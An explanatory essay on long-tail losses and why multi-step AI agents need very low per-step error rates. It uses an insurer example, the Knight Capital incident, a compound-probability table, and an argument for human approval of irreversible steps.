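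*What's Hard About Long Tails?* uses an imaginary insurer to show why counting failures without considering their cost can mislead. The insurer prevents the fires that cost it $5 million about once a year and those that cost $25 million about once a decade. This eliminates 95% of fires, but most of the expected loss comes from still rarer and larger ones. A reader objected that real insurance policies limit the payout, so the losses can't grow forever. The author agreed, and gave a real example of a single mistake that caused ruinous losses. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally let a program that generated random test orders trade on the live market. The firm corrected the error in about 45 minutes, but lost so much that it did not survive as an independent company.

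An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, needs a much lower error rate per step than a chatbot needs per answer. If each step fails independently with probability e, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of success over n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
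| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An error rate of 0.1% would be excellent for a chatbot, but an agent with that error rate per step would fail most 1,000-step tasks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in 2023 about models that write one token at a time. Arbuzov and colleagues object that errors are not spread evenly, since only 5–10% of tokens depend heavily on distant context and most of the others are easy to predict.

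An agent with a given error rate also completes more runs if its errors are concentrated in a few of them. At 0.1% per step, a run of 1,000 steps contains one error on average. If a tenth of the runs had ten errors each and the rest had none, 90% of runs would succeed. An agent that noticed and repaired nine out of ten errors would also succeed about 90% of the time, because its effective error rate would be 0.01%. But an agent can't take back a payment or restore a file that has no backup. If only five of the 1,000 steps are irreversible, having a person approve those five may prevent more harm than halving the error rate on the other 995.
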